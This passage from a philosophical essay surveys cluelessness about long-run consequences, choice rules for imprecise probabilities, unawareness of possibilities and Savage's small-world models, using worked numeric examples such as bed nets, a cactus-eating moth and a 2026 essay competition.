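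It isn't even clear whether the population grows. Parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Mogensen reports that many studies find this offsets the lives saved, while others find it does so only in part. If the population does grow, the extra people may put pressure on wildlife and resources, or they may produce more inventions. Philosophers also disagree about whether adding happy people to the world is good in itself. Greaves mentions Emily Clough's separate worry that foreign-funded health services may make governments less inclined to provide their own.

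None of these arguments is matched by an equivalent argument for the opposite conclusion. The evidence that the world is overpopulated is different from the evidence that it is underpopulated, so we can't appeal to symmetry to justify a probability of one half. A small error in the probability could also matter a great deal. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's calculation that, if value is the total of everyone's well-being, cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If bed nets raise or lower that risk at all, the effect could far outweigh the lives they save.

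Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Yim in raising the possibility that truly symmetrical evidence is not the norm. The example of the old lady provides some support for this. Seeing a stranger help her might make passers-by a little kinder, or holding up the traffic might make some drivers a little angrier. These reasons are weak, but they aren't symmetrical, and even weak reasons could matter when enough is at stake.

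If so, few real choices are purely simple. But the distinction still seems useful for sorting effects instead of choices. Helping the old lady may affect which sperm reaches which egg, but we can ignore those effects because they are still symmetrical, even if we can't ignore how helping her affects the mood of the street.

### Choosing with imprecise probabilities

Any exact probability for how bed nets will affect the next thousand years would be mostly invented. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational donor must still have a precise probability for each long-run effect, and then needs only to maximize expected value. Greaves allows that this view may be correct.

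The alternative is to use *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability assignments that represents evidence too weak or conflicted to single out one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a donation to buy bed nets does 10 units more good in the near term than the same donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. Suppose also that the long-run effects of the nets will be either 1,000 units good or 1,000 units bad, and that granting a wish has none. If *q* is the probability that the long-run effects are good, the expected advantage of the nets is:

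10 + 1,000q − 1,000(1 − q) = 2,000q − 990

When q is exactly 0.5, the advantage is 10, as it was for helping the old lady. But suppose the evidence supports every value of q from 0.4 to 0.6 equally well. Then the advantage ranges from −190 to +210, and there is no fact about where in that range it "really" lies. "Maximize expected value" no longer picks out an option, so the donor needs another rule. Several are available, and they give very different results:

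| Rule | Result in this example |
|---|---|
| *Maximality*: an option is permitted unless some other option is better on every probability in the set | Both charities are permitted |
| *Restrictive*: an option is permitted only if no other option is better on any probability in the set | Neither is permitted |
| *Supervaluational*: where the probabilities disagree about whether an option is permitted, there is no determinate answer | It is indeterminate which is permitted |
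| *Maxmin*: choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Make-A-Wish |

(The names are a trap for anyone reading the papers side by side. Greaves's "liberal" criterion is what Mogensen calls maximality, and Mogensen uses "liberal" for a stricter rule, on which a permitted option must be the best one on at least one probability in the set.)

Mogensen argues that maximality is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out. Under that rule, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer funding bed nets to granting wishes. Mogensen expects the same to hold for the other charities that evaluators rank highest, and probably for efforts to prevent human extinction, because there is so little evidence that those efforts work. Chappell, however, thinks preventing extinction may have clearly positive expected value in the long run.

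Maximality is attractive because it doesn't require a preference where the evidence doesn't support one, but it also permits some odd behaviour. In a case from Adam Elga that Mogensen discusses, someone knows that she will be offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A pays $15 if an event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and bet B does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Suppose her probabilities for the event range from 0.1 to 0.9. Bet A has an expected value of −$7.50 if the probability is 0.9, and bet B has the same expected value if it is 0.1. Maximality therefore permits her to refuse each bet when it is offered, and so to miss out on the guaranteed $5.

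Chappell raises a more serious worry, that imprecise probabilities may imply people have just as much reason to support a *For* Malaria Foundation as the Against Malaria Foundation. If so, the most likely explanation is that the set of probabilities was too wide. Mogensen admits having no proof that the set should be wide enough to leave charities unranked, and relies on the intuition that the evidence is very weak. Mogensen is even inclined to believe that the usual rankings are right, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

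Maximality still rules out some options. If the nets' near-term advantage in the example were more than 200 units instead of 10, the nets would be better on every probability in the set. This supports Cowen's main argument that some foreseen stakes are large enough to justify acting, whatever the distant future holds. Anyone who could stop a terrorist from detonating a nuclear bomb in Manhattan should stop them, even though saving the city would change who is born and might lead to another Hitler. An explosion could also encourage further attacks and wider collapse, so what little anyone can guess about the long run also favours stopping it.

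Cowen adds that the world might end soon, perhaps because of an asteroid, and that if everything later is incalculable, this possibility should decide our choice. This argument works if the later effects contribute nothing to the comparison, as in simple cluelessness, but it fails for the bed nets. There, a slim chance that only the 10 units matter can't outweigh a possible expected loss of nearly 200 in all the other cases.

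Greaves tentatively prefers the supervaluational rule because it fits how cluelessness feels. Most people faced with two equally good options, like the identical bales of hay in the story of Buridan's ass, would pick one and feel fine about it. Donors who worry about the long-run effects of bed nets don't feel fine, and some give less than they otherwise would, or nothing. If both options were permitted, or both forbidden, they would have the same moral status, and a donor could happily pick either. Under the supervaluational rule, it can be indeterminate which option is permitted, so she doesn't have that reassurance.

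However, discomfort is fairly weak evidence for a theory of choice, and Greaves gives a good reason to distrust it. People choose degrees, accept jobs and decide whether to have children when the reasons conflict in the same way, and most of them still manage to decide, so donors may be treating an ordinary difficulty as a special one.

The maxmin rule does give guidance, but it has drawbacks. It favours Make-A-Wish here only because the example assumes that granting wishes has no long-run effects, and in general it requires people to act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct. Mogensen thinks such pessimism may be rationally permissible but surely isn't required. The rule can even require someone to pay to avoid free information.

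Chappell would keep the guidance without the pessimism. On this view, saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and people should keep that estimate until someone produces a better one. This is sensible advice for a small donor with no realistic chance of resolving the debate about population. But it treats the long-run considerations as unknown, when many of them are well-known arguments that nobody can weigh. Setting them aside needs further justification, which *Clues for Consequentialists*, by Burch-Brown (2014), looks for in general patterns of action that tend to have better consequences.

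### Is this only a problem for consequentialists?

Cowen reports that Lenman sympathizes with theories in the tradition of Kant or Aristotle that focus on people's characters and the quality of their wills. Lenman accepts that unforeseeable consequences matter, but sees no clear reason to think they matter *morally*, any more than the consequences of an earthquake do. Chappell finds this strange, because a good person obviously cares about earthquakes.

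Lenman seems right about blame, since nobody should hold the Holocaust against Kühberger. But what to do is a different question, and Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight in answering it. Chappell adds that moderate deontologists, who believe in moral constraints that give way when enough is at stake, need to know how much is at stake. If distant effects count, there might always be enough at stake to override the constraints.

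We could limit the problem by counting fewer things as consequences. People often regard a causal chain as broken when someone else makes a voluntary choice, so Hitler's crimes would not be consequences of Kühberger's rescue. MIT OpenCourseWare lists this as a possible reply to Lenman, but with a doubt about whether it is still in the spirit of consequentialism. The reasons to help people in a famine don't seem to depend on whether the cause was a drought or a corrupt government.

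Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks the trouble goes deeper than ignorance. Suppose a man helps the old lady to cross instead of going to the pub. We can compare the two acts only if there is a fact about what *would* have happened if he had gone to the pub. But if the world is chancy, there is no fact about how the first coin tossed after his arrival would have landed, let alone which children people would have conceived. If the world is deterministic, the result might depend on the millisecond at which he walked in. Even if God told him which millisecond would lead to a golden age, he couldn't time his steps that precisely, a problem Hájek calls *clumsiness*.

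Hájek argues that these difficulties quickly spread to other moral theories. They are worst for any theory that relies on the objective "ought", because there may be no best option for even a perfectly informed person to find. An evidence-relative theory fares better because it needs only the probabilities of different outcomes, not a fact about which one would have occurred. It still needs an account of what to do when those probabilities are imprecise.

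Even if consequentialists are clueless, it doesn't follow that consequentialism is false. Chappell imagines someone who must pull a magic lever to the left or the right, knowing only that the fate of the world depends on it. No theory can help her choose, but it would be odd to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares cluelessness with scepticism. We may be unable to know what the external world is like, but people don't usually conclude from this that there isn't one, and cluelessness should be no more troubling for consequentialists.

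These replies defend the theory, but they leave the person at the lever without guidance. Other theories do better when something besides consequences can settle the choice. For example, a rule against deliberately harming people rules out the For Malaria Foundation, whatever its effects in a thousand years. But the rule does not help a donor choose between bed nets and family planning, because neither option breaks it and they differ mainly in their consequences.

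## Can we choose well when we have missed important possibilities?

The donor choosing between bed nets and family planning can name some of the things she is unsure about, such as population growth, and give each a range of probabilities, but she can't do that for an effect she has never thought of.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a simplified version of a decision from 1920s Australia. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep uprooting it by hand. She is unsure only whether the moth will eat the cactus. She hasn't considered that it might eat native plants instead and become a pest itself.

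Suppose, with invented figures, that getting rid of the cactus is worth 100 units more than carrying on as before, while releasing a moth that ignores the cactus wastes 10. If she thinks the moth has a 70 per cent chance of working, the expected value of releasing it is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−10) = 67, so she releases it. Now suppose she had also considered the danger to native plants, and had given it a probability of only 2 per cent and a value of −10,000. The expected value would have been 0.98 × 67 + 0.02 × (−10,000), or about −134, and she would not have released the moth.

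So a possibility with a low probability can decide a choice, while one that nobody has thought of counts for nothing, however bad it is. It also gives nobody a reason to investigate. A conservationist who put the danger at 2 per cent would probably want to see what the moth did to native plants before releasing it. (The real moth did eradicate the cactus, but some of the other species that Australians introduced to control pests turned out badly.)

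Steele and Stefánsson count someone as *aware* of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness therefore includes both absent-mindedness, as when the cook didn't think about the rum in her dessert, and gaps in the knowledge of a whole era. When Iceland got its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative. The decision-makers arguably made the right choice, but none of them considered the climate, which was one of the best reasons for it.

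### Becoming aware of something new

*Awareness growth* occurs when someone recognizes a possibility she had missed. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy a flat at first considers only whether her rent will go up. Then she realizes that her landlord might sell the flat she rents. This is *expansion*, because it adds a possibility outside all those she had in mind. Later she hears that interest rates may rise. This is *refinement*, because it splits her existing possibilities into more detailed ones, such as buying a flat and facing higher interest rates.

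*Conditionalization*, the standard rule for learning from evidence, moves probability among possibilities a person already has in mind, so it doesn't cover new ones. A proposed extension called *Reverse Bayesianism* keeps the ratios between her old probabilities fixed when she adds a possibility. Suppose the tenant thought a higher rent was 60 per cent likely and an unchanged or lower rent 40 per cent. If she now thinks of a sale and gives it 20 per cent, the other two shrink to 48 and 32 per cent, so a higher rent is still one and a half times as likely as an unchanged or lower one.

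It can be a mistake to keep the relative probabilities of old possibilities fixed when a new one comes to mind. Suppose someone wonders whether her partner and her friend are having an affair or are just warm friends. It then occurs to her that they may have been meeting to organize a surprise party for her. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, so the old ratio should change. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule about which old beliefs to hold fixed when awareness grows. A new possibility can change how someone should interpret evidence she already had, and she has to work out case by case which of her other beliefs to revise.

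### Preparing for surprises

An obvious precaution is to add "something I haven't thought of" to the list of possibilities. Philosophers call this a *catch-all*. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all covering every remaining way the world might be, because knowing what remains requires some grasp of the full set of possibilities. But they accept a more modest version, which stands for whatever a person thinks she may have left out. People often make choices using this version. For example, part of the appeal of a film festival is the chance of discovering a genre they have never heard of, and they can still compare going with staying at home.

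A more serious example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it at the scale needed, and even an organization set up to study its governance admits that most of the side effects are unknown. Suppose its expected value is 50 if nothing unforeseen happens, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a surprise with an average value of −400. The overall expected value is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−400) = −40. Someone who maximizes expected value can therefore reject a plan that looks good on the possibilities she can name.

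The weak point is the −400. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people can learn from experience where to expect surprises, which is mainly in situations that are new or very complex. People may also learn whether the surprises will be pleasant, as they often are at festivals, or unpleasant, as they have sometimes been with introduced species. But this works only if there are similar enough past cases, and it is hard to think of any when the question is how an act will affect everything that ever happens.

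### Unawareness and total consequences

The philosopher Joe Roussos argued in 2021 that people trying to improve the far future are probably unaware of the most significant long-run effects of their actions. Anthony DiGiovanni developed a related worry into a general argument in a series of essays, including *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025). A shorter restatement, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), sets out the argument's premises.

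*Impartial altruists* want the best total consequences for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni concludes that they can't justify preferring any act to any other on those grounds.

The *normative premise* is that such a preference is justified only if we have some basis for expecting that idealized versions of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give the preferred act a higher expected value than the alternative. Otherwise, the preference is arbitrary, even if the act seems good or a rule of thumb favours it.

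The *conceptual premise* is that when our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no basis for expecting our idealized selves to rate one act higher than the other, or to rate them equally. DiGiovanni rejects precise expected values in such cases because the evidence doesn't favour one number over many others. Relying on a "best guess" doesn't help, because an intuition about which act is better is one more piece of evidence to weigh.

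The *empirical premise* is that our understanding of total consequences is that vague for every pair of acts. A description such as "civilization spreads through space" covers both wonderful and dreadful futures, and nobody can supply the details that separate them. There are also outcomes nobody has thought of, and the ones people have thought of aren't a fair sample, because people may be more likely to notice hypotheses they find interesting. DiGiovanni adds that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good plan look bad.

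Greaves found complex cluelessness in choices where known considerations conflict. DiGiovanni extends the problem to all choices, including those where nobody has noticed a conflict yet. DiGiovanni evaluates each act under every plausible way of filling in the missing details, and calls the resulting range of expected values *unawareness-inclusive expected value*. If neither of two acts is better under every way of filling in the details, we should suspend judgement.

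The old lady's unforeseen effects cancelled out, but DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the same of the effects we have missed. Not knowing which way they point isn't a reason to treat the good and bad ones as exactly balanced. If we discovered one of them tomorrow, we would have to change our view of the rest, and could no longer treat them as balanced. This seems right when the discovery would be evidence about the others. For example, learning that bed nets affect politics in one unexpected way should make us suspect that they affect it in others.

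Another objection, from Greaves and William MacAskill, is that unawareness is just more missing information, and that people can still make trade-offs without that information. DiGiovanni answers that we can specify the outcomes we are trading off under ordinary uncertainty but not under unawareness. This answer is less convincing by itself, because the festival-goer can't specify her outcomes either. It also needs the claim that the value of the whole future depends on details in a way that the value of an evening out doesn't. That claim is plausible but harder to establish.

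### Reasons that don't depend on total consequences

DiGiovanni denies that the conclusion implies "nothing we do matters," because it applies only to impartial altruism and other values with a similarly enormous reach. Rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide someone who is clueless about total consequences. For example, someone can return a lost wallet because it isn't theirs, without forming any view about the next thousand years.

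Compassion is a less secure example than honesty. If it means caring equally about everyone an act affects, it is the same as impartial altruism. It can guide us only if it responds more to suffering we can see and relieve than to the suffering of unknown people in the distant future. Most people's compassion does, but an impartial altruist may regard this as a bias to overcome.

Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, considers the response that we may as well assume DiGiovanni's argument is wrong, since no act is better than any other if it is correct. One problem, which Crisford acknowledges, is that if people have other reasons for acting, the argument looks like a strong case for acting on those instead. Suppose a fundraiser is tempted to lie to donors because she thinks the money would improve the far future. If DiGiovanni is right, she can't appeal to that benefit, but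 she still has her reason not to lie.

If the argument fails, it also matters where it fails. According to DiGiovanni, someone who rejects the normative premise because she thinks she may set aside the effects she is clueless about should arguably focus on helping people in the near term. Someone who thinks she should always form a best guess has to consider as many remote and speculative factors as she can. A third person might accept the normative and conceptual premises but think that a few cautious options, such as saving money until the situation is clearer, avoid the problem. She should then choose one of those options over more popular projects.

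### The 2026 competition

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, invited essays against the argument during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that 76 were submitted. The judges chose three winners but withheld a top prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and another, Mogensen, had already defended the view that the evidence may leave charities unranked. The third, Jesse Clifton, had worked with DiGiovanni on one of the main responses to cluelessness.

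#### Tossing a coin

First prize went to Thornley (2026), for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. In Thornley's main example, a rescuer is completely clueless about whether some claim X is true. Her set of probabilities for X includes some below 1 per cent and some above 99 per cent. She has three options:

- Bet on X, which saves 100 people if X is true and nobody if it is false.
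- Bet against X, which saves 100 people if X is false and nobody if it is true.
- Save one person for certain.

Neither bet is better than the sure rescue at every probability of X. If X is only 0.5 per cent likely, for example, betting on it saves half a person in expectation. So the normative premise implies that the rescuer can't justify preferring either bet to the sure rescue. Yet the sure rescue is never the best of the three options, because whenever one bet does worse than the sure rescue, the other saves more than 99 people in expectation. Thornley thinks that choosing the sure rescue would be wrong, and that the normative premise is therefore false.

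Someone might keep the premise anyway. But the rescuer could also toss a fair coin to decide which way to bet. If *p* is the probability of X, the expected number of people saved is:

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50

The answer is 50 whatever *p* is, so the coin toss beats the sure rescue for every probability in the set. The rescuer can justify preferring the coin toss even by DiGiovanni's standard. Thornley argues that, on at least one reading, all three premises could therefore be true and the conclusion false.

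More generally, under standard assumptions, if an option isn't best on any probability assignment in the set, some random mixture of the available options does better on every assignment. Thornley therefore recommends avoiding such options and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one assignment. In practice, this means picking a probability assignment from the set and using it to maximize expected value, which is close to what many effective altruists were trying to do before they worried about cluelessness.

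It is hard to tell which options to avoid. Thornley proposed comparing an option with its near neighbours. Reflection alone is unlikely to persuade anyone that giving Make-A-Wish exactly $5 is better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01, so Thornley inferred that giving $5 is never best. A commenter pointed out that $5 might still be *no worse* than its neighbours, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. To see why, suppose the rescuer could also save 50 people for certain. That option is never better than all the others, but it ties for best when X is 50 per cent likely, and no mixture beats it.

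Clifton instead worries that being best on one probability assignment is very weak support for an option. In Clifton's example, as Aldred and Tremlett report it, someone works for a relatively responsible AI company. Staying might be uniquely best on one assignment but terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton is reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views.

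Clifton is also uneasy about the coin. Once the coin lands, the rescuer has to make one of the two bets, and she can't justify preferring either to the sure rescue. Thornley replies that the recommended options are never mixtures, so nobody needs to toss a coin. That is true, but the mathematical case against the sure rescue still depends on the coin.

Thornley seems to have refuted the claim that *no* act is ever preferable to another. But this doesn't yet help the donor with her bed nets, because she can't list her options as neatly as the rescuer can and has no easy way to tell which ones to discard.

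#### Degrees of justification

Magnus Vinding argues against maximality, a rule that ranks one option above another only if it is better under every probability assignment under consideration. Suppose A is much better than B under 999 assignments and slightly worse under one. The rule ranks neither option above the other, just as it would if the assignments were evenly split. If someone then finds a reason to drop the one assignment that favours B, the rule ranks A above B.

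Vinding argues that justification should come in degrees instead. One measure in the essay, for cases where neither option is better on every assignment, compares the midpoints of the two ranges of expected values:

score = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

A positive score favours A. Suppose there are two probability assignments, with these expected values:

| Option | First assignment | Second assignment | Midpoint | Half-width |
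|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −40 | 10 | 50 |
| B | −50 | 40 | −5 | 45 |

A is better on the first assignment and B on the second, so maximality doesn't rank them. The graded score is (10 + 5) / (50 + 45) = 15/95, or about 0.16 in favour of A. Vinding suggests putting effort into the strategies that do best on such a measure. Likely candidates include doing research that improves our estimates and building up money and skills that people can use in many ways later.

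Aldred and Tremlett report that Mogensen wasn't sure what the score means. Whether we should prefer A looks like a yes-or-no question, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to prefer A to degree 0.16. Clifton thinks the edges of the set of probabilities are too fuzzy for even a graded verdict. This is a problem for the score because it depends on the extremes. If A's lowest value were −75 instead of −40, the score would be about −0.02, favouring B.

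Clifton also objects that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the verdict. If we add a third assignment on which A and B are both worth 0, the ranges stay the same, so the score is still 0.16. But suppose another event will happen whichever option we choose, and is worth 0, 60 and −100 on the three assignments. A's totals become 60, 20 and −100, and B's become −50, 100 and −100. The midpoints are now −20 for A and 0 for B, and the score is −20/180, or about −0.11, so the measure now favours B.

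This seems a good reason to reject the formula as a measure of which act has better total consequences. Vinding offers it only as an illustration, though, and other graded measures might do better. Clifton would instead use the midpoint of the *differences* between A and B, which a shared background can't change. But that rule can produce cycles, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Vinding's complaint about the single dissenting assignment remains persuasive whichever measure one prefers.

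#### One person at a time

The other second-prize essay, by someone writing as "Impartial Partially", defends a form of *bracketing*, which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding on the rest. The worry is that different ways of dividing up the effects favour different acts, so the essay divides them by person. For each person, we ask whether one option is better for her on every probability in the set. If there is no clear answer, we set her aside. We then add up the interests of everyone who remains.

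This sounds humane, and it could explain why a donor should protect a child from malaria when she can't tell how the donation will affect anyone else. But it has a strange consequence. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal's well-being depends on our choice and on whether some event occurs, and we have no idea how likely the event is:

| Option | Event occurs? | Ann | Bob | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
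| A | Yes | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A | No | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B | Yes | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | No | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Option A is clearly better for Ann. For Bob and Cal, the better option depends on how likely the event is, so we set them aside and choose A, even though B is certain to produce a higher total. The essay defends this result by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people, and only Ann has a clear complaint if we choose B. A rival version of bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, one option is clearly better. Here the largest such group is all three people, so this version recommends B.

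Mogensen replies that the result may depend on how we pick people out. If we call whoever would get 20 under option B "Twiggy", then A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, who would get 0 under A. Twiggy is Cal if the event occurs and Bob if it doesn't. Such a description may seem like a trick when we can already name the people involved, but we often have to pick out future people by description because we don't know who they will be, and then it is much less clear which descriptions should count.

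Aldred and Tremlett report that DiGiovanni became more favourable to this version of bracketing after reading the essay, though DiGiovanni would rather divide the effects by moments in people's lives than by whole lives. Both DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt it will give much practical guidance. Donating bed nets seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows how these effects balance. If we can't set those people aside, the donor still can't tell whether donating does more good than harm.

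### Do ordinary choices have the same gaps?

Every real decision involves possibilities that nobody has considered. In an objection that DiGiovanni discusses, Ngo argues that if such possibilities don't make us clueless about ordinary choices, it is unclear why they should make us clueless about the impartial good. A commenter in an earlier EA Forum discussion, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, thinks that similar arguments apply to decisions about one's own interests, but still doesn't intend to wander blindly into the road outside a hotel.

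DiGiovanni replies that gaps matter only when they are big enough to make a comparison depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill them in. Suppose that stepping into traffic without looking would do the commenter 1,000 units of expected harm, and that the omitted possibilities could add or subtract 50. The total harm is then between 950 and 1,050, so looking first is better however one fills in the details. In the earlier bed net example, the advantage ranged from −190 to +210, so which charity was better depended on how one filled in the details.

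DiGiovanni also says that to trust an intuitive comparison, we need a deep understanding of how an act brings about its effects and a record of success in similar situations. Pedestrians have both, but nobody has either for the total consequences of an act over the whole future.

The reply explains why the commenter should look before crossing, but only by appealing to the commenter's own safety. A fatal accident would also change who is born later, and on DiGiovanni's view we can't say whether the universe would be better or worse for it. Anyone who finds that absurd will take it as evidence against one of the premises. DiGiovanni would answer that we can't directly perceive which act has the better total consequences, so a strong intuition about it shouldn't count for much. That seems fair, since most people who are horrified by an accident are thinking about the victim and the family.

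Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, points out that it is unclear when the gaps become so big that we should suspend judgement rather than trust a best guess. Buhler also objects to the most radical reading of DiGiovanni, on which we should suspend judgement about every choice. An extreme case supports this objection. If we knew that the universe would end in a minute, it would be hard to stay clueless about whether to comfort a frightened child or hit her.

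The test also depends on which ways of filling in the details are *plausible*. If we allow every story we can invent, even the road example becomes unclear, because a minor injury might keep the commenter off a plane that is going to crash. We exclude that story because we have no reason to expect it, but deciding what to exclude takes judgement that DiGiovanni's test doesn't supply. We need little of that judgement for the road but much more for a career or a thirty-year government policy, where two reasonable people could exclude different stories.

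The conservationist's decision is also somewhere in the middle. If she cares about the Australian countryside over the next few decades, she can find out what happened when people released other animals, and she can expect some unpleasant surprises even if she can't name them. That is enough to justify testing the moth in an enclosure first. If she wants the best consequences for everyone who will ever live, the history of pest control will help her much less.

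## When is a rough model good enough to act on?

The conservationist's first model of the moth left out the possibility that should have determined her choice. But a model that included more possibilities would still have been simplified, and people regularly make sound decisions with simplified models.

Leonard Savage, who came up with the example of the rotten egg, thought hard about when this works. His theory of rational choice follows the proverb "Look before you leap" rather than "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to the extreme, it requires each person to make a single decision, how to live, after considering every way the world might be. But in a passage his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage says it is "utterly beyond our power" even to plan a picnic or play chess this way. So people divide the "grand world" into *small worlds*, each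 a simplified model of one decision.

### When does simplifying leave the choice unchanged?

*サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園, 2000) reprints, with a commentary in Japanese, Savage's example of a man called Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. In the small world, these choices have three certain outcomes, but each outcome is really another gamble. The convertible is more fragile and makes up for it only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm. He will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill, and be glad he did if prices soar.

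Leaving details out of a model often doesn't matter. A rough outcome can stand in for many detailed ones if its value is their average, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the partial cure from Jill's safe drug is worth 95 if John avoids a headache and 70 if he gets one, and one patient in five gets one. The average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90, the figure Jill used, so she can leave headaches out of her model.

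She can also get her figures somewhat wrong. The safe drug leads the other two by 90 units, so it still ranks first if every figure is within 40 units of the truth. The conservationist had less room for error. She estimated that releasing the moth was 67 units better than doing nothing, but her estimate was about 200 units too high.

Averages mislead when the value of an outcome depends on the event that brings it about. Suppose Jones thinks a hot summer and a cool one are equally likely. A convertible is worth 10 units to him in a hot summer and 2 in a cool one, or 6 on average. One raffle ticket wins him the car if the summer is hot, and another wins it if the summer is cool. In a small world where the car is simply worth 6, each ticket is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. But the first ticket is actually worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the second is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.

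Savage's condition rules out this mistake. For any two prizes *f* and *g*, and any event *B* in the small world that has some chance of happening:

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

Learning that B has happened must not change how much better, on average, one prize is than the other. This condition holds if someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, because the numbers have nothing to do with the weather or Jones's health. It fails for many moral decisions. For example, a backup generator is worth most to a hospital in the same storms that cut off the power, so a planner who uses its value in an average week will underrate it.

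Savage thought people were rarely misled by small worlds that fail the test. But he couldn't find a practical way to apply it without modelling the grand world in detail, which we use small worlds to avoid. He called this difficulty "ground for caution".

Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, and Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that many of Savage's followers have forgotten this caution. Binmore compares those who apply the theory more widely to people who measure a few triangles on the ground, find that the angles add up to 180 degrees, and conclude that the same must hold for a triangle the size of a continent.

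Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with each other, but they don't require her probabilities to be accurate. On Binmore's reading, Savage expected her to ask what she would believe after each possible discovery, and to revise her gut feelings wherever the answers clashed, before applying the axioms. Savage revised his own gut feelings in Paris, after the economist Maurice Allais caught him giving inconsistent answers to a puzzle about gambles. Jones could consider every possible discovery about a car, but a scientist can't do this in her work, because she doesn't know what there is to discover.

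Binmore seems right that consistency isn't enough, since the conservationist's beliefs could have been consistent without her ever thinking of native plants. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which the model of someone whose awareness is still growing is adequate for assessing *a given decision*. It is sensible to ask this about each decision, because the conservationist's model may be fine for deciding how many people to hire to uproot cactus but inadequate for deciding whether to release an insect.

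### Why leaving things out can make a judgement more accurate

A simple model can also be *better* than a detailed one. The reason is a result from statistics called the *bias–variance trade-off*.

Suppose a charity wants to know how much a sanitation programme would help the average household in one village. It could survey some households there, or just use the national average. The national average is off by a fixed amount, because the village isn't typical. This is *bias*. The survey has no bias, but its result depends on which households happen to be in it. This is *variance*. For an estimate of this kind:

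expected squared error = bias² + variance

Say that the village differs from the national average by 3 units, and that the benefit varies between households with a standard deviation of 12. Then:

- The national average has an expected squared error of 3² = 9.
- A survey of 9 households has one of 12²/9 = 16.
- A survey of 36 households has one of 12²/36 = 4.

With fewer than 16 households surveyed, the charity does better to ignore the local data. Detailed models have the same problem as the small survey because they estimate more quantities from the same data, and so fit more of its chance variation.

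Collins, in *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, describes a 1999 study in which Czerlinski and colleagues compared simple rules with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that combines all the clues. The task, across 20 data sets on subjects as different as school dropout rates and the fertility of fish, was to pick which of two cases scored higher, for example which of two schools had more dropouts. One of the simple rules was "Take the Best". Someone using it checks the most reliable clue first, decides on that clue alone if the two schools differ on it, and otherwise moves on to the next.

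Regression used 7.7 clues on average, and Take the Best used 2.4. On the data used to set up the methods, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and Take the Best 75 per cent. On new data, regression fell to 68 per cent and Take the Best to 71 per cent.

Three points is a small lead, and statisticians now have better ways to keep a detailed model from fitting chance patterns. Still, throwing away two thirds of the clues did no harm. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, review other cases in which using less information and computation led to more accurate judgements. Such rules are called *heuristics*. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, argue that we have to test how well a heuristic works in an uncertain world, and can't dismiss it in advance because it ignores information.

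The contest counted every mistake equally, but in moral decisions some mistakes are usually worse than others. A rule that picked the right drug 94 per cent of the time would be very accurate by the contest's standards, but Jill shouldn't follow it, because she needs to be more than 95 per cent sure.

### Can an agent do without a model?

If two or three clues are often enough, perhaps an agent could act well with no model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed something like this in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can just keep looking and reacting.

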